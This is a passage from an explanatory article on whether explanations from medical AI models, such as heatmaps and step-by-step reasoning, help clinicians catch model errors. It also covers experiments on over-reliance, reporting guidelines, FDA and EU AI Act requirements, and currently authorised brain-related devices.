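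In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues objected, as Rudin had, that a heatmap doesn't show how the model used the highlighted area, and warned that people tend to assume the model relied on the same features they would have. They concluded that current explanation methods can help developers inspect a model but cannot reassure a doctor about one patient's result, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

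*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management*, a 2026 review, says that clinicians need reasons that fit accepted medical thinking, as they would from a colleague, but don't need to follow every calculation. It also cites a systematic review which found that the need for transparency depends on the stakes, and that an accurate but opaque model can be acceptable for low-risk screening.

London's argument does little to help a team with 80 patients. Drugs like lithium were accepted because of trials on the kind of people who would take them. A classifier tested on a few dozen patients and healthy volunteers has no comparable evidence behind it, so it would fail London's standard as well as the stricter one.

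Some radiologists seem to share London's priorities. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, a 2026 interview study, radiologists said that before trusting an AI system they would need scientific validation, an assessment by an independent body and a chance to test it themselves on thousands of mammograms. They said they would still put their own opinion first.

This disagreement is partly about ethics, because a patient may deserve reasons even if the reasons don't improve the diagnosis. But researchers can test the claim that explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes.

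### Experiments on doctors

The best-known test is a randomised experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe it for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

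Every participant saw some cases with advice from a reasonably accurate model and others with advice from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced each answer.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
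| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which could have alerted an attentive reader to the problem. But the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a gain that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but heatmaps are unlikely to undo most of the damage.

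Rainey, Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern with bone X-rays. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), they showed student and qualified radiographers either a heatmap or a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students looked at abnormal cases.

Long experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists.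 The size of the drop may differ in practice, because the suggestions came without explanations and a real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust.

Explanations in words look more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, 20 of whom listed neuroradiology as a specialty, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

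Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. A list of five diagnoses gave no significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

The study's other results give reasons for doubt. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. In the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although restricting the analysis this way also removed cases in which the reasoning might have mattered most. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30%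 of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a single diagnosis. With the list of five, they adopted the model's top choice 80% of the time.

The evidence that explanations can help doctors use good advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help doctors reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them. In two studies, clinicians relied on the AI just as much after researchers added explanations or built the tool into the normal workflow.

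Many evaluations ask doctors only whether they like an explanation. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports a "100% trust score" from five doctors. One trusted the system fully, and the other four trusted it conditionally and wanted more clarification. The survey can't show whether that trust was deserved. Given Jabbour and colleagues' results, an explanation that raises trust in a poor model could make diagnoses worse.

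Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues describe more direct tests of understanding. In forward simulation, a doctor sees a patient's data and the explanations and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the doctor predicts how the output would change if, for example, the hippocampus were larger. Both tests come close to measuring what Lipton called simulatability, so doctors should do far better with a linear model that has three features than with one that has 71,631.

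### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Two sets of guidelines for research papers on prediction models do not require the models to be interpretable. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report, including how the researchers measured calibration and usefulness in the clinic. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's participants, predictors, outcomes or analysis could have biased its results.

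Studies outside psychiatry also do badly by these standards. *Radiomics Using Fused PET and CT Data for Prognostic and Diagnostic Modeling*, a 2026 review of scan-based models for head and neck cancer, applied PROBAST+AI to 100 studies and rated every one at high risk of bias. Common reasons were missing calibration checks and no correction for picking the best of many models.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a company would need the FDA's authorisation to sell a brain scan classifier for diagnosis, however simple the model was.

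Malcom and Smith report that the FDA has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The principles the FDA issued with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2024 are less strict. Under them, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when available. A black-box model can meet these principles if its manufacturer is open about how well it works and for whom.

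The European Union's AI Act has stricter written requirements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them under existing device law. The AI Act's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer here would be a hospital or clinic. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also state the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and limitations. Another article requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's answer that Dratsch and colleagues measured.

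These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, a year later than originally planned.

The details could still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. European standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply, and by October 2026 had published only one, on quality management. A manufacturer therefore can't yet be sure whether an attribution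 map, a list of weights or a well-written manual would satisfy Article 13.

### Which tools doctors can already use

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, mostly for radiology. Those for the brain mainly measure or flag things that a radiologist could check. NeuroQuant measures the volumes of brain regions, including the hippocampus, and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age. Viz.ai's stroke software alerts a specialist to suspected blocked arteries. Icobrain aria looks for the swelling and small bleeds that some Alzheimer's drugs can cause.

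No authorised product seems to diagnose a psychiatric disorder from an MRI scan. The closest is NEBA, an EEG test that the FDA authorised in 2013 to help assess children and adolescents for ADHD. It is a very simple classifier, based on the ratio of two brain rhythms, and clinicians may use it only alongside a full evaluation. Canvas Dx, authorised in 2021 to help diagnose autism in young children, uses questionnaires and home videos rather than scans.

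In 2022 the FDA cleared SAINT, a form of magnetic stimulation for people whose depression has not responded to drugs. Its software uses functional connectivity from each patient's brain scan to choose where to stimulate. The patient already has a diagnosis, so the scan only guides the treatment.

### Lesions, diagnoses and treatments

How much explanation doctors need depends largely on whether they can check the answer without it. If software marks a possible stroke on a scan, the radiologist can look at that spot, so the mark is enough explanation and it hardly matters whether the network is interpretable. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025), four radiologists favoured systems that describe findings in words, as their own reports do, and highlight regions to examine. Marks don't help with lesions the software misses, so the radiologist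 still has to know the software's sensitivity and read the whole scan.

If a classifier's explanation for a diagnosis of depression is that the connection between the thalamus and the motor cortex is unusually strong, a psychiatrist has no way to see whether that is true or whether it matters for this patient. The psychiatrist would gain more from a calibrated probability based on people with similar symptoms, and from a warning when the patient differs from the people the model was trained on, for instance in age, medication or movement during the scan.

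Neurologists who treat dementia fall in between, since they know which regions the disease affects and can compare the scan with memory tests. The two neurologists in the dementia study wanted explanations limited to three to five key facts. They also worried that showing patients examples of similar people could cause unnecessary anxiety, because nobody can predict one person's decline with certainty.

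Choosing a treatment also involves the patient's preferences, which no scan contains. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) had 22 doctors, 13 of them psychiatrists, choose antidepressants for three fictional patients. One patient, Emma, was very worried about sexual side effects and weight gain. The software estimated that she had a 46% chance of recovery and a 25% chance of sexual problems with sertraline, compared with 39% and 5% with bupropion.

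The doctors saw the probabilities alone, a ranking with weights that three senior psychiatrists had fixed in advance, or a ranking with sliders that let them set the weights themselves. On a five-point scale of usefulness, they rated the sliders 4.2, the fixed ranking 3.4 and the probabilities alone 3.3. They changed their initial choice in 33% of cases with the sliders and 16% with the fixed ranking, which seems to mean about six changes against three. The probabilities were simulated, and the experiment did not test whether the new choices were better.

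The sliders show how the software combines the probabilities, but not how a model arrived at 46%. Emma's decision depends more on whether the 46% is right. The two drugs differ by seven points, so an error that large could reverse their ranking on recovery. To confirm a predicted 46% to within 3.5 points, researchers would need results from about 780 similar patients who had taken the drug. *Blocking the Reflection*, a 2026 review, describes a model that chooses among ten antidepressants using data from 9,042 patients, or about 900 per drug. The model had an AUC of 0.65 and was not yet in clinical use.
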